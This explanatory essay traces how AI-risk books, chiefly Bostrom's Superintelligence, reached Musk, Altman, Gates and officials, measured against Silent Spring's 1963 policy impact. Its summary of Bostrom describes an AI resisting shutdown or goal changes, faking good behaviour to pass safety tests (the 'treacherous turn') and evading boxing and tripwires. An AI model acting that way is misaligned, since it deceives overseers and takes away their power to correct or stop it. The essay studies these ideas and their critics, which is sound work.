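# How popular books carried AI risk arguments to executives, donors and officials

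## What it means for a book to influence a decision-maker

Since 2014, a few books for general readers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The best known are *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Alignment Problem* by the writer Brian Christian, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. Technology executives, donors and legislators have praised or quoted several of them, but it is harder to tell whether the books changed what those people did.

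| Book | Author | Year | Intended reader | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Academics and patient general readers | A machine far more capable than people would be very hard to control, so the control problem needs solving first |
| *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | 2017 | General readers | Advanced AI could lead to very good or very bad futures, and people should choose among them now |
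| *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | 2019 | General readers and AI researchers | Engineers should stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and build ones that stay unsure of what people want |
| *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | 2020 | General readers | Machine-learning systems already pick up aims and habits that their designers did not intend |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | The public and officials | Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so governments must stop its development |

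### The argument the books share

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Bostrom did not claim to know when it would arrive, but he thought it would probably follow quickly once machines reached roughly human level. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a person playing against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. The person cannot predict the program's moves but can be fairly sure of losing.

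Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually intend, and these writers hold that nobody yet knows how to do it reliably for a very capable machine. The machine's intelligence would not correct its goals if the orthogonality thesis is correct. This thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The reason for expecting bad goals changed between 2014 and 2025. Bostrom worried that most goals, once programmers translate them into code, have consequences that the programmers did not foresee. Yudkowsky and Soares write about neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers that a training process adjusts and that nobody can read as instructions. The developers of these systems never write the goal down, so they cannot correct a bad one by editing a line of code.

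A bad goal would matter less if people could notice and fix it. Here the argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. More computing power would help, so the machine has a reason to turn as much matter as it can reach, including the Earth, into computing hardware. It will not finish the proof if someone switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, even without malice. The outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

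A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others. The orthogonality thesis establishes at most that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, not how often real training methods would produce one. Instrumental convergence concerns systems that consistently pursue long-range goals, and a sceptic may doubt that AI systems will work that way. The books also differ in how much a reader must accept. Christian writes mostly about machine learning already in use, and his material is far more relevant to badly chosen goals than to extinction. So a senator or an executive who says that one of these books made an impression may have been persuaded by only part of it.

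### Three uses of a book

Scholars who study how governments use social science faced a similar difficulty decades ago. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes seven things it can mean for policymakers to use research. Weiss hoped that understanding them would help social scientists influence policy more and feel less disappointed by how little they influenced it.

Writers in this field commonly distinguish three kinds of use, which apply to books as well as research papers. Direct use, which they usually call "instrumental", means that a reader takes a particular decision because of something in a book, as when a minister cancels a programme after reading a chapter on its dangers. Conceptual use means that a book changes how a reader thinks or talks about a matter, without leading to a single identifiable decision. Symbolic use means that a reader cites or displays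 a book to support a position they already hold, or to win someone over. A government can use research symbolically even before it is finished, by citing an ongoing study as the reason for not acting yet.

Direct use is probably the rarer kind of influence, though it is the kind most people picture. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the standard picture of a lone official who starts with a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and applies it to a decision. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, draws on that article and a career spent between research and policy, and judges this conceptual use likely to be far more common than direct use.

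If a book can matter by changing how people think, even when no decision results, then admirers of almost any book can claim that it mattered. Landry et al., in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, report the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. They also describe a different approach, which places use on a scale tied to the stages of making a decision. On such a scale, receiving a document ranks low, understanding it ranks higher, and letting it change one's thinking ranks higher still.

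A book can also influence decision-makers through people who are not in charge. The sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld, in *Personal Influence* (1955), developed the theory of two-step flow, which holds that media reach most people through a smaller group of attentive opinion leaders. Their main evidence came from interviews with women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, so applying the theory to cabinets and boardrooms is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. *Superintelligence* runs to about 350 pages, and a busy official is more likely to hear about it from an adviser than to finish it. In that case, the evidence of reading will be in the adviser's papers, and the official will hear the adviser's version of the book.

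### A five-step scale of evidence

The evidence that a book influenced somebody ranges from a photograph of a bookcase to the minutes of a meeting. It helps to put the possibilities in order, from weakest to strongest:

1. The book is on the person's shelf or reading list.
2. The person recommends it.
3. The person uses its argument.
4. The person says that it changed their mind.
5. A record, such as minutes, a memo or an official report, ties it to a decision.

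Documented reading, meaning a public record that a named person read or recommended a book, can be weak evidence of influence, because the person may not have read the book. Staff may write the reading lists that politicians and executives publish. Publishers and campaigners send books to people who never asked for them, and many buyers never open the books they buy.

Recommending a book takes little effort, and publishers solicit recommendations. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) describes how this worked for *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. Carson's agent, Marie Rodell, expected critics to call Carson a crackpot, so she sent advance proofs to scientific experts and prominent people. The publisher's advertisements then carried lavish praise from Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas. Douglas may have been sincere, but his praise reached the public as part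 of a sales campaign. An endorsement may equally be a courtesy to a friend.

A person who uses a book's argument may not have got it from the book, because the argument usually has other sources. Researchers had discussed machines that resist shutdown in papers, lectures and blog posts before any of the five AI books came out, and a speechwriter may have supplied the passage. A person's statement that a book changed their mind looks like much better evidence because it names the cause, but it depends on memory. People simplify the history of their own opinions, and reading a book makes a neater story than years of conversation with colleagues who all leaned the same way.

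Even a record that ties the book to a decision doesn't prove that the book made a difference. Officials sometimes name a famous book in a report to borrow its standing, which is symbolic use. And a decision that did follow from a book might have been made anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened had the book not been written or read (the counterfactual), but one can look for indirect evidence in what the person or agency was already doing, whether others in the same position acted similarly without the book, and whether somebody else was ready to make the same case.

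### *Silent Spring* and the pesticide report of 1963

*Silent Spring* reaches the top of the scale, and enough documents survive to seriously examine what would have happened without it. After the Second World War, American farmers and government agencies began using DDT and other synthetic insecticides in enormous quantities. Rachel Carson, a biologist who had written bestselling books about the sea, described how these chemicals persist in the environment, build up in the bodies of animals and return to people in their food. *The New Yorker* printed the first of three excerpts on 16 June 1962, and Houghton Mifflin released the book on 27 September, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

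One early reader was Richard Garwin, a physicist then serving on the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a book chapter from the 1970s that Princeton University put online in 2019, reports that he handed out copies of the articles at the committee's next monthly meeting and urged his colleagues to investigate pesticides independently. Jerome Wiesner, the committee's chairman and President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, started such a study several months later, after Kennedy had expressed concern.

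Kennedy's part is better known but less clear. At a news conference on 29 August 1962, a reporter said scientists were increasingly concerned about the long-range effects of DDT, and asked whether Kennedy had considered having the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service take a closer look. He answered that they already were, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". He did not say that he had read the book or announce a study by his science advisers.

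Later accounts add details that Kennedy left out. The Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds* states that the excerpts disturbed Kennedy and that he then asked his advisers to check them, but it gives no source for his reaction. Powell's *Miss Carson's Book*, an extract from a biography of Carson, treats his answer as a promise of a government investigation. A blogger who transcribed the committee's report remembers a reporter asking Kennedy whether he had read the book, but the transcript of Kennedy's remarks contains no such question. That transcript shows only that Kennedy referred to the book in public. Garwin is the person whose reading is documented, along with an action that followed from it.

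Wiesner's panel had nine members, including university scientists, the director of an agricultural research station and a conservationist from the Audubon Society. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* recounts that officials from the Department of Agriculture treated pesticides as an all-or-nothing matter and refused to discuss the merits of particular chemicals. Scientists from the chemical companies stressed safety and the cost of developing new products. Carson spent most of a day with the panel, and its members found her more moderate than they had expected from the dramatic passages of her book.

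The President's Science Advisory Committee published *Use of Pesticides* on 15 May 1963. The panel wrote that pesticide use must continue and praised the gains in food production and disease control. But it also called for an orderly reduction in the use of persistent pesticides, with the goal of eliminating the persistent toxic ones. It found that regulators had set some limits for residues on food without adequate experimental evidence. The panel credited Carson by name, writing that people had been generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until *Silent Spring*. In a statement at the front of the report, Kennedy announced that he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations.

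This is about as good as evidence of direct use gets. A named adviser read the text and asked for an inquiry, the inquiry took place, its report named the book, and the president ordered agencies to act on the report. Some results came quickly. The panel wanted to end "protest registration", which let companies keep selling pesticides that the Department of Agriculture had disapproved, and the Secretary of Agriculture strongly supported the change, according to the hearing record of the Senate Subcommittee on Reorganization and International Organizations. Other results took much longer or never came. While the panel was still at work, the Department sprayed Norfolk, Virginia, with a pesticide considerably more toxic than DDT, despite the panel's vigorous objections. The Environmental Protection Agency did not stop licensing DDT until 1972, and Mart notes that farm use of pesticides had doubled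 by 1994.

There are good reasons to think the government would have taken some action on pesticides without Carson. Mart lists the earlier alarms: federal spraying against fire ants and gypsy moths in 1957 that killed fish and birds, a lawsuit by Long Island residents in 1958, and a scare in 1959 over cranberries contaminated with a cancer-causing weedkiller. On 1 August 1962, four weeks before he mentioned Carson, Kennedy opened his news conference with thalidomide, a sedative whose effects had made chemical safety an urgent subject independently of her work. Federal departments had set up a joint board in 1961 to review pest-control programmes, and the Department of Agriculture had begun to move its research towards more selective methods.

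None of this was an independent review, though. The 1961 board consisted of the same departments that ran the spraying and, according to the President's Science Advisory Committee, had never recommended ending a programme. The National Academy of Sciences also had committees on pesticides. One of them gave two pages to the wildlife killed by agricultural pest control. Its reports could include only what every member approved, and several members had close ties to the Department of Agriculture and to manufacturers. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* concludes that without *Silent Spring* the government would probably have kept relying on such advice, because advisory committees rarely raise new issues themselves.

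The chapter argues for the value of independent scientists, so its conclusion about Carson is a convenient one. It is still persuasive, because we can see what officials had apart from her book: they were using the Academy's reports. Without Carson, tighter rules on pesticides would probably have come in some form during the 1960s or 1970s, but a critical report with the president's name on it would probably not have come in May 1963. She brought the decision forward and put it in front of people whom the Department of Agriculture did not control.

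### What the magazine did that the book could not

Nearly all of the events that led to the inquiry happened before *Silent Spring* went on sale. Garwin handed round magazine articles. Mart reports that by the middle of August, newspapers had run numerous editorials and news stories, three members of the House and one senator had read passages into the congressional record, and Carson had received more than 400 fan letters. The New York Review of Books points out that Kennedy was referring to the extracts when he spoke of "Miss Carson's book." *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* reports that the panel met over eight months. Counting back from 15 May 1963, this suggests it began in the middle of September 1962, about two weeks before publication.

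The serial made the argument public three months before the book, and in a shorter form. The magazine version contained about a third of the text, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. A committee member could copy it, carry it to a meeting and expect busy colleagues to finish it. *The New Yorker* also had educated, urban readers, including the kind of people who sit on presidential committees. Rodell's advance proofs may have reached some of them too, but in the surviving account of the committee, the argument arrived through the magazine.

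The shorter serial version made a slightly different argument from the book, and scholars disagree about how it differed. Mart compares two of their views. Gary Kroll finds the serial more conservative because it dwelt on harm to people and said less about the balance of nature. Priscilla Coit Murphy thinks readers could have taken it as more radical, even as a call to ban all pesticides, because many of Carson's cautions and sources were missing. Either way, the people who started the inquiry were responding to a text that differed from the book. Anyone looking only for officials who owned *Silent Spring* would have missed Garwin.

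The bound book influenced far more people, though later. It contained the documentation that Carson's defenders needed once the chemical industry began to attack her. The Book-of-the-Month Club chose it for October, and Carson wrote happily to a friend that the club would take it to farms and hamlets where nobody read *The New Yorker*. It stayed on the bestseller lists into 1963. On 4 April of that year, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary about the book, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced hearings on pollution, including pesticide regulation. The hearings opened on 16 May, one day after Kennedy released the report, and Carson testified on 4 June.

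## 2014 and early 2015: Superintelligence reaches technology executives

Khatchadourian reported in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a profile in *The New Yorker*, that Bostrom's supporters compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*. Powerful people took up both books within weeks. But Bostrom's early champions were technology executives rather than government scientists, and most of the evidence they left is short public remarks.

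Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. He had been planning a general book on existential risks, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology, but the chapter on AI kept growing until he pasted it into a new file. Oxford University Press published the resulting book, Superintelligence, in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September.

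### Bostrom's argument, step by step

An early chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes five possible paths to superintelligence. Programmers could build an artificial intelligence. Engineers could scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer. Parents could select embryos for intelligence over several generations, people could connect their brains directly to computers, or networks and organisations could become collectively much smarter. Bostrom expected machines to become the most intelligent and doubted that brain implants would achieve much. Having several paths strengthens his case, because a reader who rules out one still has to consider the others.

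He then asks how long the "takeoff" would last, meaning the step from a roughly human-level machine to a superintelligent one. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He reasons from a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but later the machine supplies most of it, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, or faster if recalcitrance falls. But if each step is much harder than the last, progress may be slow even when the machine supplies the effort.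 Nobody in 2014 could measure recalcitrance near the human level, so this is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

One of his reasons, he told Khatchadourian, is that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical. Researchers might work for decades to get AI from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then the idiot, and pass the genius almost at once, before anyone became alarmed. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

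The length of the takeoff affects how many competitors there will be at the end. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. Rival laboratories would have time to copy the leader's methods and hire its staff during a thirty-year takeoff, but a rival that started six months behind would not have time to do so if the takeoff lasted a week. A reader who expects a slow takeoff can reject the argument at this point, and will then worry about a world of many competing systems instead.

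Bostrom argues that a machine could pass safety tests before its release and still be dangerous. In what he calls the treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. A machine with bad goals has good reason to pass its operators' tests if it understands that they would shut it down or alter it for misbehaving. He imagines years in which smarter driverless cars crash less often and smarter robots cause fewer accidents. Everyone concludes that more intelligence makes machines safer, which holds true until a system is intelligent enough to fake good behavior. Good test results cannot refute this argument, which makes it worrying but also hard to check. A critic can answer that machines would probably be bad at deception before they became good at it, and that their makers might catch them at that stage.

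Giving the machine a harmless goal is no easier. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into a grin, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Limiting the goal doesn't obviously help either. In an undated blog post, *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, Hogarth cites the example of a machine that has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. It makes them quickly, but it can never be certain that it hasn't miscounted, so it commandeers the resources of the known universe to keep checking. The example works only if the machine values nothing except getting the count right. Bostrom argues that programmers would have to put in every other value deliberately.

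That leaves methods of control, which Bostrom divides into limits on what the machine can do and attempts to shape what it wants.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Confine the machine and restrict its contact with the world | It may persuade its keepers to let it out |
| Incentives | Arrange matters so that cooperation pays | They may fail once the machine no longer needs people |
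| Stunting | Restrict its hardware or its information | A machine weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful |
| Tripwires | Shut it down automatically at signs of danger | A clever machine may avoid setting them off |
| Direct specification | Write down the rules or goals it must follow | Rules have loopholes and unforeseen consequences |
| Domesticity | Give it only modest ambitions | "Modest" is hard to define precisely |
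| Augmentation | Start with a mind that has decent motives, such as a copy of a human one, and enhance it | The motives may change along the way |
| Indirect normativity | Have it work out what people would want if they were wiser | The instructions for working this out must themselves be right |

Bostrom regarded the first four as temporary help at best, and he put more hope in shaping the machine's values. Hogarth describes one proposal in which machines already known to have safe values would build a slightly smarter machine, check its values, and repeat the process. Hogarth found it terrifying that a company or country racing to be first would be unlikely to take such care.

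### How a dense book became usable

*The Daily Telegraph* called *Superintelligence* "a hard read". The science editor of the *Financial Times* complained of its opaque language but found the case for starting work on the problem convincing. Khatchadourian found some portions so speculative that they were hard to take seriously.

But a reader can get the main idea from the opening fable. A flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl to help build their nests and protect them. Finding an owl egg will be difficult, so they put off learning how to tame owls until they have one. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow with a bad temper, thinks they should learn to tame owls first. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle. The fable is about a page long and easy to retell in conversation.

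Other passages in the book are also easy to repeat. Bostrom compares people facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb, and readers need no technical background to understand his paperclip machine. Like the magazine version of *Silent Spring*, these passages reached people without the author's cautions. People who repeated the paperclip example rarely mentioned that Bostrom had written that many of the points in his book were probably wrong.

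The publisher's name also helped. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks" and that academics avoided it for fear of resembling them. Executives risked less by citing an Oxford professor's book from Oxford University Press than by citing an internet forum, even though many of the ideas had first developed on such forums. Khatchadourian describes Bostrom's contribution as bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of existing ideas.

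*Our Final Invention*, an earlier book by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, offers a rough test of how much the imprint mattered. Thomas Dunne Books, an American trade publisher, released it in October 2013. Barrat interviewed AI researchers and gave much the same warning as *Superintelligence*, including the intelligence explosion and instrumental convergence. Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, reviewed the book in *Scientific American* and praised its "clear, plain language". He wrote that the argument had until then been confined mainly to science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts. Baum was part of that circle, and he disclosed that he knew Barrat, had received a free advance copy and was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

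Barrat's book, which was plainer and had a similar message, went on sale nine months before Bostrom's. Musk recommended both, but Altman and Gates chose Bostrom's. This suggests that authority mattered more than readability, although Bostrom also had better timing. Three months after Barrat's book appeared, Google bought DeepMind, a British company whose software had taught itself to play Atari games, reportedly for half a billion dollars. Khatchadourian suggests that *Superintelligence* got such a strong response because of recent advances in AI. Two books are too few to separate the effect of the publisher's reputation from that of timing.

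Khatchadourian calls *Superintelligence* a *New York Times* bestseller. More precisely, it ranked seventeenth on the newspaper's specialist list of bestselling science books for August 2014. That is a good result for a philosophy book from a university press, but Musk recommended the book to his followers that month, so we can't tell from the ranking how well it would have sold without him.

Sales figures also leave out people who heard the argument from Bostrom in person. He travelled abroad nearly every month to give talks, including at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington. Some listeners could have repeated the argument accurately without reading the book.

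### What Musk, Altman and Gates said

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted on 3 August 2014: "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." In another tweet he called Barrat's book "worth reading", and in a third he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'potentially more dangerous than nukes'* (2014) reproduces all three tweets.

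Within a day, on 4 August, ABC News reported in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) that Musk had written the tweet after reading the book. People had retweeted or favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's article *Elon Musk*. The American edition would not come out for another four weeks, so many Americans first heard of *Superintelligence* as the book that had alarmed Musk.

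The tweet alone is a recommendation, the second step on the five-step scale. By the following spring Musk had moved to the third step, using the argument. On 29 March 2015 Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, interviewed him and Bill Gates at the Boao Forum, a business and political conference in southern China. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted to put "vastly more effort into AI safety than we should into advancing AI". This is very close to Scronkfinkle's advice, although Musk could have heard the same thing from several people by then.

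Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young technology companies, when he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015. He began by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended Bostrom's book as "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

Altman's post belongs on the third step, because it uses several of the book's arguments. He uses instrumental convergence to explain why a machine need not hate people to kill them, and he warns that progress could look slow before it suddenly goes "vertical". But he puts his praise for Bostrom in brackets and begins it with "Incidentally". He also draws on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he says he learned that programs often achieve their targets in ways nobody predicted, and much of his reasoning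 comes from biological evolution. He never says in the post that the book changed his mind. The post shows that he agreed with Bostrom and admired the book, but not whether he already held these views before reading it.

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and one of the world's largest philanthropists, praised the book at Boao. He said that his view of the risk was no different from Musk's and that he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, according to *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research group at Cambridge University. He asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" China Daily (2015) also reported that day that Gates had mentioned the book.

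Gates's Boao remark is also a recommendation, and he made it after he had taken a public position on AI. Emerj, a market-research company, lists his statements about AI in order and finds that press attention rose sharply on 28 January 2015, when he briefly mentioned his concern in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He may have read Bostrom before then, but the Boao remark doesn't show whether he had.

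Gates recommended *Superintelligence* again in June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology-industry event, along with *The Master Algorithm*, an introduction to machine learning by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 2 books we should all read to understand AI* (2016) quotes his remark at the conference that AI is "the most exciting thing going on". He was evidently recommending Bostrom's book to people who wanted to understand a promising technology as well as to people who feared it.

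Organisations that worked on AI risk quickly used the Boao remarks. FHI, Bostrom's own institute, posted the recommendation on its website, and CSER did the same in mid-April. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, Tegmark (2015) wrote that his Future of Life Institute was honoured that Gates had called its new research programme "absolutely fantastic". These posts are symbolic use in reverse, because advocates who already believed the argument cited a famous reader in support of it.

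### What the book added to Musk's worry

Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* (2014) said that the book had "clearly" had a deep impact on Musk. As evidence, it cited his tweet about the boot loader, which he posted after recommending the book. The dates make this hard to accept, at least if "impact" means that the book first made Musk afraid of AI.

On 17 June 2014, sixteen days before *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind, before Google bought it, and in Vicarious, another AI company. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, quotes him saying that he wasn't looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". He thought AI could have a dangerous outcome and mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which a military computer system tries to exterminate humanity. So he was worried enough about AI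 to invest in it before the book went on sale. Unless he had an early copy, his worry came from elsewhere. Possible sources include Barrat's book, which had been out for eight months, and conversations with people in the companies he was backing.

Musk was also meeting people who studied the subject professionally. According to a CSER post from October 2014, he had joined the centre's advisory board several months earlier. He may have joined before or after he read Bostrom, but the centre was a second source of the same ideas at about the same time.

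The book may still have changed how Musk thought about a danger he already feared. When the CNBC interviewers asked what anyone could do about it, he answered "I don't know." In October, he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at the international level. In a long critical review, the AI researcher Goertzel (2015) interprets Bostrom as arguing for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps even restricting it to a few government-approved researchers. If Musk read the book the same way, it could have given him the idea of regulation. But he could also have got it from something else in the four months between the two occasions.

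Musk's language also changed. In June he talked about a film, but by August he was tweeting about "digital superintelligence". He then made a point similar to Bostrom's with different imagery, telling students in Massachusetts that building AI was "summoning the demon" and describing a man with a pentagram and holy water who feels sure he can control it. Later, at Boao, he talked about funding safety research ahead of other AI work.

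This evidence supports conceptual use at most. Bostrom's book probably helped Musk turn a vague fear into a more definite problem that researchers could work on and governments could regulate. It was also a more respectable source than the Schwarzenegger film he had cited earlier. Musk would very probably have kept warning about AI without the book, since he had started before it appeared. It is less certain that he would have talked so much about safety research. That possible influence matters more, because within eighteen months he had funded a safety research programme and helped to found OpenAI.

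Musk himself later gave a different account, in which the turning point was a personal dispute. In April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of betraying its founding mission. Fortune (2026) reported that he traced the whole of OpenAI's history to a single insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) explains that Page had called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who cares more about humans than about a potentially sentient AI. Musk also claimed to have met President Obama in 2015 to describe his fears. Because he was suing OpenAI, Musk had obvious reasons to present himself as humanity's defender, and a quarrel is easier for a jury to follow than the influence of books.

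Musk's effect on the book's reputation is at least as well documented as its effect on him. His tweet put *Superintelligence* in the news before Americans could buy it, and when Gates praised the book at Boao, he also endorsed Musk's view of the risk. This looks like the two-step flow that Katz and Lazarsfeld described, with Musk as the opinion leader and other billionaires among the people he reached.

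### Objections from AI researchers

Other people in business were unimpressed. Roger McNamee, a co-founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners, told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" in a world of mass surveillance and unwinnable wars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* He thought there was a good chance that people would pollute the Earth beyond repair before the technology worked.

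Many AI researchers were equally dismissive. The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist at Baidu, whose chief executive had interviewed Musk and Gates. Ng said he didn't worry about the danger for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The remark implies that the problem is very distant and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early.

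Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". He was more careful in his interview with Khatchadourian, agreeing that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had written a short paper on them decades earlier, but then concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively. Much of his disagreement with Bostrom was about timing. He said no responsible person expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, and he wanted to see evidence of faster progress.

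Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook and one of Bostrom's strongest supporters in the field, answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the comment in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell granted that AI still needed several breakthroughs, but said the story showed that these can happen overnight. He knew of no proof that the problems Bostrom described were not real.

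The Szilard story undermines confident dismissals better than it supports Bostrom's own expectations. Unlike Szilard, many researchers waited decades for a breakthrough that didn't come, and plenty of them worked in AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would match human intelligence "in a visible future". But Russell could also point to his own colleagues, who kept telling him about progress they hadn't expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for pictures. Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw.

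Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence being close. Hogarth noted that experts in the surveys Bostrom cited gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Bostrom worried that the control problem might take longer to solve than AI itself, so even 2075 could be too soon. If he was right, Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars fails, because settlers would have time to notice the crowding and respond. But Ng could reasonably doubt that researchers in 2015 would design the right safeguards, because they didn't know how a superintelligent machine would work.

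Some critics objected more to the spirit of the discussion than to the timing. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that it was "really about religion" and that people were dramatising their beliefs with a story about the end of days. Bostrom complained about his critics too, writing in *A Difficult Topic* (2015) that people form opinions on the subject too quickly, force new ideas into familiar clichés, and insist on bringing up science fiction.

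Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, agreed with Bostrom that AI would be hard to control but disagreed about when it would arrive. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London in 2015, he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He admitted that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

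Another audience member told Bostrom that people couldn't even control computer worms and would have to work with or for advanced AI without being able to contain it. Bostrom replied that he was a little frustrated because some people thought the problem was hopeless, others thought it would solve itself, and both groups concluded that nobody needed to do anything now.

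## 2015: a research grant and the founding of OpenAI

Some of Bostrom's famous readers acted in 2015. In January, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI safe. In December, he and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a laboratory that would build advanced AI. *Superintelligence* recommends something close to Musk's grant, but it warns about the kind of race that OpenAI joined. A later lawsuit made the founders' emails public, so we can compare what they wrote at the time with what they have said since.

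### The Puerto Rico letter and Musk's grant

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), co-founded by Tegmark, held its first conference in Puerto Rico over the first weekend of January 2015. FLI circulated an open letter on AI to the participants and published it on 12 January with more than 150 signatures. Musk signed it, along with the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the founders of DeepMind.

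The letter was four mild paragraphs long. The signatories wrote that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and they asked for research on how to gain such benefits while avoiding "pitfalls". Tegmark wanted a text that both sides of the argument could sign. He even got Oren Etzioni to sign, who thought one-sided press coverage of the dangers was giving the field a bad name. So signing the letter doesn't show that a person accepted Bostrom's argument or had read him.

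Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote a twelve-page paper to go with the letter. They divided the research they wanted into four problems: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security (can outsiders tamper with it?) and control (if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?). Some of their examples were close to everyday engineering, such as whether a self-driving car should accept a small chance of a major accident to avoid a large chance of a minor one. They discussed superintelligence last, quoting Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, on the possibility of losing control of such machines.

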